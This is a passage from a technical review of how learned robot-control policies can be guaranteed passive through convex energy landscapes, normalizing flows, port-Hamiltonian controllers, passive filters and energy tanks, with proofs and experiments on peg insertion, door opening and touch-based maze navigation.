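and the last layer outputs Ψ. Adding convex functions together gives a convex function as long as no weight in the sum is negative, since a negative weight would turn a bowl upside down. The program therefore replaces every negative entry of W_i with zero. The entries of U_i can have either sign, because U_i x is a linear function of x and stays convex. The activation function g is convex and never decreases, which preserves convexity from one layer to the next.

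Khader and colleagues also leave out the constant offsets that layers normally have. Every layer then outputs zero when x is zero, so Ψ(0) = 0. Since g is never negative, the goal is a minimum. The policy uses the slope of Ψ, so the program differentiates the network at every control step.

Two small networks take the velocity as input and output the entries of a triangular matrix L, which defines the damping matrix D = LLᵀ. The program keeps the diagonal entries of L positive by setting negative values to zero and adding a small constant. A triangular matrix with a positive diagonal is invertible, so vᵀDv = ‖Lᵀv‖² is positive for every nonzero velocity v.

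The learning algorithm can set the underlying numbers to anything it likes. It needs no penalty for instability and no check afterwards.

### The proof

The theorem has two parts. If nothing touches the arm, the goal is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that the arm settles there from any starting state. If something does touch it, the arm is passive at its interaction port. The storage function is

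E = ½xᵀSx + Ψ(x) + ½ẋᵀM(x)ẋ

which is zero when the arm rests at the goal and positive in every other state. Differentiating E and substituting the equation of motion cancels the landscape terms, and the Coriolis terms vanish as they did for the plain arm. What remains is

dE/dt = ẋᵀF − ẋᵀD(ẋ)ẋ ≤ ẋᵀF

which proves passivity.

The published proof of convergence has a small gap. It states that dE/dt < 0 when F = 0, but dE/dt is zero whenever the velocity is zero, as with the pendulum. The weaker inequality that does hold, dE/dt ≤ 0, would by itself allow the arm to stop halfway and stay there.

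LaSalle's theorem closes the gap. Suppose the arm could remain at rest at some position x. Its acceleration would be zero too, so the commanded force would have to vanish:

Sx + ∂Ψ/∂x = 0

Multiplying by xᵀ gives xᵀSx + xᵀ∂Ψ/∂x = 0. For a convex function with its minimum at zero, xᵀ∂Ψ/∂x ≥ Ψ(x) − Ψ(0) ≥ 0, so the second term can't be negative. The first term is positive unless x = 0. The arm can therefore stay at rest only at the goal, and the theorem is correct.

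Only this last step needs convexity. The passivity inequality would hold for any smooth Ψ that is bounded below, even one with hills. Convexity guarantees that the arm reaches the goal, but it also means Ψ can't have a hill that pushes the hand away from an obstacle.

The theorem's two parts also depend differently on the gravity model. If the gripper picks up a 1.5 kg bottle that the model doesn't include, the bottle's weight adds potential energy. This energy has a lower limit because the arm can lower the bottle only so far. The arm therefore remains passive, but it settles below the goal.

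### How much margin the structure guarantees

People may generate some energy, so the size of the passivity margin that the network guarantees matters, and it is very small. Suppose the diagonal entries of a two-by-two L are both 0.1 and training sets the off-diagonal entry to 2. The smallest eigenvalue of D, which is the damping in the least damped direction, is then only about 0.000025 N·s/m. The theorem still holds, but almost any energy a person generated in that direction would exceed the margin.

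Adding a constant matrix εI to D guarantees a margin of at least ε for all weights, and the proof still holds. A designer could set ε to the cautious value of 31 N·s/m from the previous section, but this would produce the same heavy drag.

### Exploration noise

Reinforcement learning has to try things out. The most common algorithms do this by adding random noise to each command, and the theorem doesn't cover a policy with such noise. If the noise is n, the energy balance without contact becomes

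dE/dt = ẋᵀn − ẋᵀD(ẋ)ẋ

At low speed, the noise term can exceed the damping term because it shrinks in proportion to speed, while the damping term shrinks with the square of speed. For example, at any speed below 0.5 m/s, a 2 N push along the direction of motion adds energy faster than a 4 N·s/m damper removes it.

Backward pushes do not cancel forward ones either. If a 2 kg mass receives a fresh random push with a standard deviation of 2 N every 10 milliseconds, its kinetic energy rises by 0.0001 J per push on average. With the same damper, the mass keeps jittering at about 5 cm/s instead of settling. This motion is hardly dangerous, but neither part of the theorem holds any longer.

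*Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) makes the general point that a system driven by continuous random noise, such as Brownian motion, cannot be passive along every individual path. One can require only that it create no energy on average. Even this weaker property requires noise orthogonal to the gradient of the stored energy, which ordinary exploration noise is not.

Khader and colleagues avoid the problem by randomising the weights instead of the commands. They use the *cross-entropy method*. In each round, they draw 15 sets of weights from a normal distribution over all the network's weights, run one attempt with each set, and refit the distribution to the three sets that earned the most reward. The weights stay fixed during an attempt, so the policy is noise-free and the theorem applies to it. The arm is therefore passive during training as well as afterwards.

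The disadvantage is that the method learns only one number, the total reward, from a whole attempt. Standard policy-gradient methods learn from every step.

### Inserting a block and a peg

The simplest test, run in simulation, was to steer a block with two perpendicular forces along a curved path into a slot with 2 mm of clearance. The block was 50 mm on each side and slid on a surface without turning. With only the ordinary spring Sx, the policy never solved the task. The convex network solved it with and without the spring, though the convergence proof applies only with it.

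At the start of training, with random weights, the policies were all provably stable and moved the block smoothly toward the goal, but none got it into the slot.

The researchers then had a simulated seven-joint arm try to insert a 23 mm peg into a 25 mm square hole. The policy controlled only the hand's position, while a fixed impedance controller held its orientation. In both simulated tasks, an ordinary network trained with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, did worst. That comparison changes both the network and the search method, so it can't show that the energy structure made the difference.

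Finally, they trained the policy on a real YuMi, an industrial robot made by ABB, with a 27 mm peg and a 28 mm round hole. Training always began from the same pose. Afterwards they varied the starting joint angles at random and ran 15 trials at each level of variation.

| Standard deviation of each starting joint angle | Successful insertions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 rad (1.1°) | 15 of 15 | 100% |
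| 0.04 rad (2.3°) | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| 0.05 rad (2.9°) | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| 0.1 rad (5.7°) | 5 of 15 | 33.3% |

Khader and colleagues credit global stability for the successes from unfamiliar positions. It probably helps, since it draws the hand toward the hole from anywhere. But the theorem applies to all 60 trials, so it cannot explain why success fell by two-thirds. During contact, the theorem still guarantees stability but no longer guarantees that the hand reaches the goal. A peg stuck against the rim of the hole, with the contact force balancing the pull of the landscape, still satisfies the theorem.

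### What the policy cannot do

The landscape has a single lowest point, so the policy handles only tasks that end at one fixed position. It can't stir a pot or wipe a table in circles. The robot also needs full actuation, meaning a motor for every direction in which it can move. Ordinary arms have this, but walking robots don't.

Khader and colleagues add that the proof extends to the hand's orientation only if it is described by Euler angles, which are three successive rotations. If an arm has more joints than the task needs, its elbow can move while the hand stays still. The proof must then include the kinetic energy of all the joints, and it relies on joint friction to bring the elbow to rest.

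According to the paper, energy shaping may also be more restrictive than an unconstrained network, although an input-convex network can approximate any convex function. Leaving out the offsets restricts the network further. Restoring them would require an extra calculation to find the minimum and move it to the goal.

The last restriction is that the surroundings must be passive. Khader and colleagues don't consider this serious, because most objects have no motors, but they name other robots, powered mechanisms and human users as exceptions. For a robot that works near people, this is the most important restriction. The paper reports no trial in which a person pushed the arm.

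### A mixture of springs

An earlier policy from the same group is easier to interpret but less flexible. Khader, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Guaranteed Reinforcement Learning for Contact-rich Manipulation*, used a form called i-MOGIC (integrated motion generator and impedance controller). One spring and damper pull the hand to the goal, and several others pull it toward intermediate points:

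u = −S⁰x − D⁰ẋ − Σ_k w_k(x)[S^k(x − x^k) + D^kẋ]

The weights w_k depend only on position, so each extra spring acts mainly in its own region. The arm is passive if all the stiffness and damping matrices are positive definite and the stiffness matrices are symmetric.

The learning algorithm searches over these matrices directly. It draws them from a Wishart distribution, which produces only symmetric positive definite matrices, so it can never try an unstable policy. In the twentieth round of training, the policy inserted the peg in 11 of 15 attempts on a real YuMi robot with 0.5 mm of clearance.

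In the simulated version of the task, the policy never succeeded unless the researchers first chose starting values for the springs that would bring the hand close to the hole. It also failed at one of the three block-insertion tasks, even with 16 extra springs. The ordinary neural policy used for comparison failed at that task too.

### A spring in distorted coordinates

Khader, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stable Normalizing-Flow Control for Robotic Manipulation*, kept a single fixed spring and damper and learned the coordinates in which they act. A network φ maps the real position x to a distorted position y = φ(x), and the policy is

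u = −JᵀS[φ(x) − φ(x_goal)] − JᵀDJẋ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ. In the distorted coordinates, the energy landscape is always the same round bowl. In real space, it can have curved valleys and need not be convex.

The network is a *normalizing flow*, which is always invertible. Each layer leaves some coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the others. The unchanged coordinates are still available at the output, so one can recompute the scale and shift and undo them. Two different positions therefore never map to the same y, so the landscape has only one minimum. The proof follows the same steps as the one for energy shaping, and this time it does use LaSalle's theorem.

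The group trained this policy with PPO, so its guarantee holds only once the exploration noise is switched off. The experiment still isolates the effect of the structure, because the comparison network also used PPO. The table gives the results for a simulated peg-in-hole task over 100 rounds of training.

| Initial noise (N) | Policy | Rounds until 90% success | Average distance from goal (m) | Average joint torque (N·m) |
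|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Normalizing flow | 63 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | Ordinary network | Not reached | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| 2.0 | Normalizing flow | 60 | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | Ordinary network | 73 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 3.0 | Normalizing flow | 56 | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| 3.0 | Ordinary network | 57 | 0.20 | 2.6 |

The structured policy learned well with little noise. The ordinary network needed three times as much noise to learn equally fast, and at that level it strayed twice as far from the goal and used almost three times the torque. The structured policy therefore has a benefit for training physical robots, even though the theorem doesn't formally apply during training. With the most noise, it lost nearly all its advantage in learning speed.

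On a real robot, the policy learned to fit a gear onto a shaft, succeeding 90% of the time after about 50 rounds. The researchers did not try the ordinary network on the robot because they saw no obvious way to protect the robot from the network's early behaviour. The structured policy needed about four times as much computation as an ordinary one, and they had to halve the size of the flow to run the policy in real time.

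The fixed spring also needs tuning. In the 2021 comparison, the normalizing-flow policy failed both simulated tasks with its default stiffness. It needed twice that stiffness for the block task and four times for the peg task. The energy-shaping policy learns its own stiffness, so it had no such setting to tune.

### Controllers with their own stored energy

The policies so far have no memory, since they compute the force from the present position and velocity alone. A *port-Hamiltonian* controller has an internal state ξ and an energy function H(ξ), and it obeys

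ξ̇ = (A − R)∂H/∂ξ + Gv, with output y = Gᵀ∂H/∂ξ

Here v is the input, A is skew-symmetric and only moves energy around inside the controller, and R is positive semidefinite and only removes energy. Therefore dH/dt ≤ vᵀy, and the controller is passive for any energy function H that is bounded below. A designer can make H, A, R and G neural networks, as long as A remains skew-symmetric and R remains positive semidefinite.

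Furieri and Galimberti (2021), in *Distributed neural network control with dependability guarantees*, built deep policies of this kind for networks of port-Hamiltonian systems. Stability holds for all weights, and in simulation the policies performed as well as general neural policies. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Neural Port-Hamiltonian Models for Nonlinear Distributed Control*, extended the idea to controllers with a finite gain, which also limits the effect of outside disturbances. They tested these controllers on wheeled robots that had to meet without colliding and on small electrical grids. Neither paper tested a robot arm in contact with anything.

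A port-Hamiltonian method's guarantee can still depend on training rather than only on its structure. *Neural Energy Casimir Control for Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2021) adds penalties to the training objective to shape the energy function at the goal, so stability there depends partly on how well training goes.

Cancelling gravity depends on an accurate model of the robot. *Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control* (Kamboj, Dey and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this weakness with a controller that adds a learned potential to the robot's natural one instead of replacing it. The method alternates between learning a model of the robot from data and improving the controller on that model. The theory bounds how far the real system can end up from the goal, given the model's error. Kamboj and colleagues have validated the method only on simulated pendulums, which have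 far fewer moving parts than an arm.

### Passive filters fitted to data

Zhang, Wang and Forni (2026), in *Passive iFIR filters for data-driven velocity control in robotics*, gave up neural networks altogether. Their controller makes the robot follow a commanded velocity. It computes the force as a weighted sum of recent velocity errors plus a term proportional to the sum of all past errors:

u(t) = Σ_k H_k e(t−k) + T_sΓ Σ_k e(t−k)

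The second term is integral action, but it sums velocity errors, whereas the robot with the bottle summed position errors. Velocity errors summed over time give a displacement, so the term behaves like a spring and is passive whenever Γ is symmetric and positive semidefinite.

For the first term, passivity means that

F(θ) = Σ_k (H_k e^{−jkθ} + H_kᵀe^{jkθ}) ≥ 0

at every frequency θ from 0 to π. This is the same requirement of nonnegative damping at every frequency that the robot with the bottle violated. A computer can't check infinitely many frequencies, so Zhang and colleagues require F to exceed a small positive number on a grid. They also force the coefficients H_k to shrink quickly with k, which limits how far F can dip between grid points. A large enough number therefore guarantees passivity at all frequencies.

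To fit the coefficients, the researchers move the robot for a few minutes and record its forces and velocities. They then calculate the velocity errors that would have accompanied that motion if the robot had already behaved as desired, and find the coefficients that best turn those errors into the recorded forces. Because the objective and constraints are convex, the solver finds the best passive controller of this form. This took minutes in the reported experiments.

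They tested the method on a Franka Research 3 arm that swung a flexible wooden strip one metre long. The passive filter followed the desired response with 41% less error than PID, the standard industrial controller, tuned on the same data. The improvement was 74.5% in the most demanding test of hand velocity. But with a shorter, stiffer strip, PID was 3.2% better after both controllers were refitted.

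When the researchers removed the passivity constraint and asked for a faster response, the controller became unstable in most tests, and the growing oscillations tripped the robot's speed limits. In a separate simulation, they added a small neural network, with its output limited to 2 N per axis, to a passive PID controller. The network fitted the training data without any passivity constraint, and in one setting it caused a lasting oscillation and almost doubled the tracking error.

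The guarantee requires fast sampling, and the controller is linear and doesn't adapt as the arm moves to a new region. It also needs a velocity command r, and whatever supplies that command can add energy at the rate uᵀr. A neural policy that supplied r to a passive filter would therefore not itself become passive.

### Cameras and tasks with several steps

Both extensions are difficult because the landscape changes during the motion. Suppose the arm has to pick up a cup and then put it on a shelf. The controller could switch from a landscape Ψ₁ with its minimum at the cup to one, Ψ₂, with its minimum at the shelf. At that moment the stored energy jumps by Ψ₂(x) − Ψ₁(x), even though nobody has touched the robot. Khader and colleagues say their proof does not allow such sequences.

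A camera creates the same problem continuously. If Ψ depends on the current image, someone who moves the cup also changes Ψ, and the stored energy can rise without any work at the interaction port. A partial solution is to have a second network choose the weights from a single picture taken before the arm moves. Because the theorem holds for all weights, the arm would be passive until the next picture, but it could not react to visual changes before then.

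Work from 2025 and 2026 solves part of the problem. *Geometry-aware Policy Imitation* (2025) proves convergence to a whole demonstrated path instead of a single goal, using half the squared distance to the path as the Lyapunov function. *Let the Dynamics Flow* (2026) combines stability guarantees with flow matching, a technique for generating varied motions from demonstrations, but leaves multiple goals and image input to future work. Both proofs concern the velocity the policy commands, so they would not establish passivity when the robot touches something.

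*Geometric Visual Servo Via Optimal Transport* (2025) connects a depth camera to a port-Hamiltonian controller and proves asymptotic stability. The proof is for a control law with fixed gain matrices and one target pose, whereas Khader and colleagues use learned networks.

Researchers who start from modern vision policies usually have the policy move the set-point of an impedance controller. *Constraint-Decomposed Impedance Control from Generative Policy for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) proves a passivity-like inequality for such a system, but only for a simplified model with constant inertia. The paper states that the result does not establish physical passivity in contact while the set-point moves.

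Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, come closest to current practice. They worked with three camera-based policies, two of which also take language instructions. They fitted a port-Hamiltonian model to human demonstrations and used it to estimate how much energy each policy's commands would supply compared with a person's. From this they calculated a single factor for softening the impedance controller, without changing the policy.

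On a real arm, the three policies' average success over four tasks rose from 50% to 73%, from 58% to 80% and from 60% to 78%. With ten trials per task the individual figures are rough, but every policy improved on every task, including a two-step task of moving a salt mill and then a pepper mill into a tray.

This is good evidence that energy is a useful quantity for tuning vision policies. The method doesn't guarantee passivity, because the moving set-point can still supply energy and, as Yang and colleagues point out, the method enforces no limit on energy while the robot runs. A *passivity layer*, a filter between the policy and the motors, enforces such a limit. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) uses a layer of this kind, which places no restrictions on the network's form.

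## Can an energy limit make any trained policy passive?

An energy tank can make any trained policy passive, even one that someone else trained without considering energy. The control program deducts from the tank the energy that the policy's commands put into the arm, and it cuts off the motors when the tank is empty. The protection this gives people depends mostly on how much energy the tank holds at the start and on what the arm does after the motors are cut off.

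### The tank and its link to the motors

The tank has one state, a number x_c, and its energy is V_c = ½x_c². If w is the vector of torques that the policy asks for, Zanella and colleagues link the tank to the motors with two rules:

τ_c = (w/x_c) x_c = w

ẋ_c = −(w/x_c)ᵀq̇

The first rule looks pointless, because x_c cancels and the motors simply produce w. But it shows that the same factor w/x_c appears in both rules with opposite signs. The link is therefore skew-symmetric and can only move energy between the tank and the arm. The tank loses exactly what the motors supply:

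dV_c/dt = x_cẋ_c = −wᵀq̇

Adding this to the arm's own energy balance cancels the motor power and leaves

d(E + V_c)/dt = ẋᵀF − q̇ᵀDq̇ ≤ ẋᵀF

The arm and the tank together are passive at the interaction port, with E + V_c as the storage function. The calculation assumes nothing about w, so w could come from a neural network, a joystick or a random number generator.

The rules divide by x_c, so they fail when the tank is empty. The program therefore applies w only while V_c is at least a small threshold ε, and commands zero torque below that.

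The tank still needs this check even if its energy is defined as e^x, a proposal meant to avoid the check because e^x is positive for every x. Califano and colleagues show this with a simple example in which a constant force F̄ accelerates a mass m from rest and the tank starts with 1 J. After time t the tank holds 1 − F̄²t²/(2m) joules, whichever formula defines its energy. With 1 kg and 1 N, the tank is empty after 1.41 seconds. In the exponential version, x reaches minus infinity at that moment, and the equations become undefined, just as they do when x_c reaches zero.

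### Counting energy one step at a time

A policy issues commands in discrete steps, so the program needs a version of the tank that works in steps too. Suppose the motors hold the torque w_k constant during step k, which lasts from time kT to (k+1)T. The energy they put into the arm is then

∫w_kᵀq̇ ds = w_kᵀ(q_{k+1} − q_k)

The program needs only two readings of the joint angles to compute this, with no velocity estimate and no model of the arm. Zanella and colleagues point out that the result is exact for any step length, provided that the torque really is constant and the position sensors sit at the motors. They update the tank's energy e_k with the rule

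e_{k+1} = e_k − max(0, w_kᵀ(q_{k+1} − q_k))

When the motors brake the arm, w_kᵀ(q_{k+1} − q_k) is negative and the tank's content stays the same. The tank can only empty.

The theorem says that, with this rule, every step satisfies

(E_{k+1} + e_{k+1}) − (E_k + e_k) ≤ ∫ẋᵀF ds

where the integral runs over the step. To prove it, integrate the arm's energy balance over one step and write R_{k+1} ≥ 0 for the energy lost to friction. The left-hand side becomes

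w_kᵀ(q_{k+1} − q_k) − max(0, w_kᵀ(q_{k+1} − q_k)) − R_{k+1} + ∫ẋᵀF ds

The first two terms add up to zero or less, and so does −R_{k+1}, which leaves at most the integral.

Suppose a motor applies 10 N·m while its joint turns 0.02 rad in the same direction during each control step. Each step draws 0.2 J, so a 2 J tank lasts ten steps, or a fifth of a second at 50 commands per second. If something blocks the joint, the same torque draws no energy, however long the motor keeps applying it, so the tank doesn't limit how hard a stationary robot presses.

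The inequality alone does not establish passivity, because a storage function needs a lower limit and the inequality would still hold if e_k fell without limit. The cut-off provides a lower limit, but the program can calculate how much energy a step used only after the step. If the tank holds 0.1 J, a step that uses 0.2 J leaves it at −0.1 J. Setting ε to at least the most energy a single step can use prevents this. The assumption of constant torque and exact readings is harder to satisfy on real hardware.

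### What the arm does when the tank is empty

When the torque is cut, an arm without separate gravity compensation falls. If 5 kg of arm and load drop by half a metre, they release roughly 25 J, or twelve times the energy in a 2 J tank, and reach 3.1 m/s. The theorem still holds during the fall because the storage function includes the arm's potential energy.

A designer can instead leave gravity compensation running outside the tank. After the cut, the arm floats and friction slows it, though an unmodelled load would still make it sink. The designer can also brake the joints, which Zanella and colleagues recommend for training on a real robot. Both options keep the arm passive.

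The basic cut-off also prevents the motors from slowing the arm. A policy that was about to stop the hand before it reached a person can no longer do so, even though braking would take energy out of the arm. Califano and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by allowing any command that would return energy to the tank, even when the tank is low.

Going limp is an especially poor option for a flying robot. In *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (Brunner, Giacomini and colleagues, 2022), such a robot pushes a cart of unknown mass. Three of the controller's terms can generate energy, including the one that regulates the pushing force. Each has a *power valve*, a factor that shrinks the term as the tank runs low. Gravity compensation, the software spring and the damper keep running, so the robot stops pushing but stays in the air.

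Brunner and colleagues also refill the tank with energy the dampers remove from the motion. This lets the robot work longer but uses up the passivity margin. If a damper dissipates power d and a fraction η of it goes into the tank, the surplus is only (1 − η)d until the tank is full. With η = 1 the robot is still passive, but until the tank is full, the damper leaves nothing to cover the energy a person might generate. Without refilling, all the energy lost in braking adds to the margin.

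*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) scales the whole command. Let p be the absolute value of the power that the policy's command would produce, P_max a power limit, E the tank's content and Δt the length of a step. The layer multiplies the command by

γ = min(1, P_max/p, E/(pΔt))

If the policy commands 10 N·m at 1 rad/s, which is 10 W, and the limit is 5 W, the motor produces 5 N·m. The last ratio keeps a step from using more energy than the tank holds, as long as the speed doesn't change much within the step. But because p is an absolute value, braking also drains the tank, and once the tank is empty the motors can't slow the arm. *A Novel Safety-Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions* (Michel, Saveriano and Lee, 2024) also limits power, and its tank avoids abrupt switching.

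### Any finite task fits in a large enough tank

The theorem holds for any initial tank content. If a task takes a finite amount of energy, a designer can fill the tank with more than that, and the tank will never limit the robot. The robot then behaves exactly as it would without a tank, yet it is formally passive. Zanella and colleagues say this reduces the method to "a trick to formally prove passivity".

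The earlier example, in which a policy made a 2 kg mass swing ever faster by varying the stiffness of its software spring, shows how much the tank's initial energy matters. Suppose the tank has to supply the energy that each rise in stiffness adds to the spring, and the program blocks any rise for which the tank holds too little energy. The first rise adds 1.72 J, and each later one adds 63% more than the one before.

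| Initial tank content (J) | Rises in stiffness before the tank runs out | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 7 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 19.1 |

The proof covers all four rows. A tank that starts with 2 J stops the dangerous behaviour almost at once, but one that starts with 100 J lets the mass reach a speed that could badly injure someone. A claim that an energy tank makes a robot passive therefore means little unless it comes with the tank's initial energy and a justification for that value.

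A tank that never refills eventually stops any robot that keeps working, so someone or something has to refill it. Califano and colleagues assign this job to a supervisor, a higher-level program that decides how much energy each task should get. They acknowledge that passivity is lost when the supervisor refills the tank, because the added energy does not come through the interaction port. The refilling protocol also has to be worked out case by case, and they ask whether the framework is worth using at all for complex tasks.

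### Task energy

The most natural way to justify a budget is by the amount of energy the task needs. The *task energy* e* of a policy is the smallest initial tank content that lets the policy finish its task without emptying the tank. It depends on both the policy and the tank's rules. Under the no-refund rule, it is the sum of all the positive energy steps over the task.

Zanella and colleagues estimate the energy the task needs by running the trained policy without the cut-off for 100 episodes and taking the highest total. They then fill the tank to slightly more than that. If the tank empties, the robot has used more energy than in any of the trial runs, so something is probably wrong. The door may be jammed, or a person may be in the way.

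Later attempts can use more energy than the highest of 100 totals. Under the same conditions, the next attempt has a 1 in 101 chance of doing so, and the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of such attempts that would exceed the maximum is just under 3%. These figures don't apply under new conditions. A heavier door, for example, would need more energy even if nothing went wrong. The maximum can also be too high, because one clumsy attempt that wastes a lot of energy raises the budget for every later one.

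They tested the procedure in a simulation in which a seven-joint Panda arm had to turn a handle and open a door whose position varied between episodes. The policy, which they downloaded from a public benchmark, commanded joint velocities 50 times a second. They measured the policy's task energy, then applied an outside force strong enough to make it use more. Its energy consumption kept growing without the tank but stopped at e* with it.

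This confirms that one can add a tank to somebody else's policy without retraining it. It's weaker evidence that the tank catches problems that arise on their own, because the researchers chose the force so that the tank would run out. They also compared only energy consumption, not how often the door opened.

### Should the policy know about the limit while it learns?

Training without an energy limit does not teach a policy to save energy, so its task energy may be needlessly high. Training with the tank in place could lower the task energy and would protect a real robot during its early, clumsy attempts, but the tank causes a problem for the learning algorithm.

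Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume the *Markov property*, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and command. A tank breaks this assumption if the policy can't observe the tank's level. From the same pose and speed, the same command accelerates the arm if the tank has energy left but lets it go limp if the tank is empty. For most algorithms, the proof that learning converges to the best policy then no longer holds.

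Zanella and colleagues suggest two fixes. One is to add the tank's level to the policy's observations, which may require retuning the learning algorithm. The other is to end the episode when the tank runs out and start the next one with a full tank, so that no episode continues with a limp arm.

If training ends the episode when the energy tank is empty, rewards must never be negative. With a reward of -1 per step, a full 500-step episode would total -500, while emptying the tank after 20 steps would total only -20, so the policy would learn to waste energy as fast as possible.

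They write that this second repair restores the Markov property. Strictly speaking, it does so only in part, because when the episode ends still depends on a tank level that the policy doesn't observe. From the same arm state, one episode can end at the next step while another continues. The repair still worked well enough in their experiment.

The task was to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging to upright and hold it there. The researchers trained five policies without an energy limit and measured their task energy. They then trained five more with early termination, using the measured amount as the tank's initial energy.

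Both groups reached the same average reward and final error. During training, the unlimited policies used up to almost 50 times as much energy as the limited ones. The limited policies took longer to converge because the early endings interrupted their exploration. Once trained, they used less energy for the task and moved more smoothly than the unlimited ones.

The 50-fold difference mostly reflects how much energy the unlimited policies wasted while exploring, since an episode that ends when the tank is empty can hardly use more than the tank held. The lower consumption after training is more interesting, because the tank already held enough for the unlimited policy and nothing forced the new policy to use less. The procedure is awkward for real robots because finding the energy budget requires a fully trained policy, and that first policy has to learn in a simulator or without this protection.

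### A maze explored by touch

The passivity layer mentioned at the end of the previous section comes from a 2025 experiment at the Italian Institute of Technology, in which researchers combined a limit during training with a limit during use. A robot arm had to find its way through an unknown maze without a camera, feeling for the walls with a force sensor. Its policy moved the set-point of an impedance controller by up to 3 cm per command in each of two directions and chose a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m for each direction.

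The researchers compared policies trained with and without energy limits, each run with and without the passivity layer. All four designs also had to keep the contact force below 40 N.

One limit capped the total energy the policy could take from the tank at 4 to 10 J, and another capped the rate at 0.3 to 0.7 W. The main use of this energy is to raise the spring's stiffness while it is stretched. Going from 300 to 1,000 N/m at a 3 cm stretch, for instance, uses 0.315 J. A 4 J tank holds enough energy for twelve such increases, and with a flow limit of 0.5 W, each must last at least 0.63 seconds.

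To teach the policies about the limits, the researchers first collected 40,000 steps of experience, including 1,363 violations. They used these data to train a *safety critic*, a second network that predicts how likely a command is to lead to a violation. They then trained the policies in simulation, with ten random seeds for each combination of limits.

Adding limits generally reduced the number of successes during training, although policies with the loosest energy budget, 10 J, did better than those with no energy limit. Flow limits reduced successes the most, because they kept the policy from changing the stiffness quickly and so from exploring the maze. Tighter budgets also reduced the number of times the force exceeded 40 N, and with a flow limit it never did.

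After training, the researchers picked three seeds for each of four settings and ran 100 episodes per seed, under the same limits as in training.

| Energy limits | Force violations | Budget violations | Flow violations | Successes per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| 4 J | 0 | 26 | 0 | 91.3 ± 3.9 |
| 8 J | 2 | 0 | 0 | 99.3 ± 0.9 |
| 8 J and 0.7 W | 0 | 7 | 0 | 62 ± 40.1 |

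The policies in the first row had fewer rules to follow, so their perfect score doesn't make them the best. In the last row, results varied widely between seeds. An average of 62 with a spread of 40.1 is possible only if one policy finished about 6 of its 100 episodes and the other two finished more than 80. The table lists 114 episodes without success in that row but only 7 violations, so most of the failures were not violations.

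In the 4 J row, policies that had learned to save energy still exceeded the energy limit in 26 of 300 episodes, so training alone doesn't guarantee passivity. A safety critic is a statistical estimate, so it can be wrong in any state.

The researchers then ran the same policies under a shared energy budget of 6 J and flow limit of 0.5 W. Without the layer, the policies trained without energy limits did worst because they consistently broke the flow limit. With the layer, the policies from the first three rows succeeded in almost every episode. None of the policies broke an energy limit, and the only two force violations occurred with the 8 J setting.

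Part of the improvement with the layer comes from the scoring. Exceeding 0.5 W counted as a failure even if the robot was moving safely through the maze, and the layer made exceeding it impossible. The same policies had solved the maze every time when their energy wasn't scored, so the comparison does not show that they were unstable without the layer.

It does show that a layer can restrict a policy that has never encountered it without ruining its performance. The layer could have done so, because it changes the effect of the policy's commands. In this task, policies could succeed without energy-aware training, but the training reduced energy consumption, and the policies with the 4 J setting used the least. Those trained without limits drained the tank fastest, which would matter in a longer maze.

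Finally, the researchers ran the best policy from each setting three times on a real Franka Panda arm, without further training. They report that the robot finished every experiment without violating the force or energy limits, but they also show the policy trained without energy limits failing where the robot has to turn around. It isn't clear whether the layer was on in that trial. The energy curves for this policy come from runs with the layer, but the researchers describe the failed behaviour as non-passive in the caption, which suggests that the layer was off. Either way, three trials per policy are too few to show much.

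The layer also does not guarantee full passivity at the interaction port, however many trials it passes, because when the tank is empty it stops the stiffness from rising but still lets the policy move the set-point. The researchers describe the result as a standard impedance controller with constant stiffness, which is passive only if the set-point stays still. At 1,000 N/m, moving the set-point 3 cm away from a hand at rest stores 0.45 J in the spring, more than the rise in stiffness in the example above. Energy from moving set-points is a wider problem for current policies.

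### Budgets of 312 joules and 125 kilojoules

In *Passive Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Control for Safe Convergence in Cyber–physical Systems*, Piccinelli, Meli and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot that both stays passive and reaches its goal. Their main test was a cart on a 40 cm rail that had to swing up a pole and balance it, using only the motor that moves the cart.

Their policy observes the tank's level, which is the first of the two repairs above. During training there is no cut-off. The algorithm instead treats an empty tank as a cost and maximises

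(J − λJ_C)/(1 + λ)

where J is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost and λ a weight. Whenever the average cost exceeds its threshold, the algorithm raises λ, so saving energy gradually becomes more important. The researchers state plainly that this doesn't guarantee passivity afterwards. The optimisation may not satisfy the constraint, and the policy learns about the cost only in states that it visits. When the trained policy runs, they therefore add a passivity layer that cuts the force to zero when the tank is empty.

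Near the goal, a second controller takes over, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which is a standard feedback law computed from a linear model of the machine. The switch happens when a Lyapunov function of the linear model, V = xᵀPx, falls below a threshold σ, where x contains the positions and velocities and P comes from the LQR calculation. The researchers choose σ by sampling points on the boundary V = σ and checking that V decreases at all of them.

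In simulation, the policy trained with the energy cost used less energy than both a policy trained without it and a conventional swing-up controller. During training, however, the two kinds of policy used about the same amount, whereas with the pendulum the difference was 50-fold. One likely reason is that Piccinelli and colleagues did not end episodes when the tank ran out.

On the real cart, both learned policies brought the pole upright. The energy-aware policy took less than three seconds, and the conventional controller took five. However, all three eventually emptied the energy tank. The researchers had based the energy budget on the conventional controller's consumption in simulation. That estimate was too low for the real machine, where friction that their model described poorly made all the controllers issue noisy commands.

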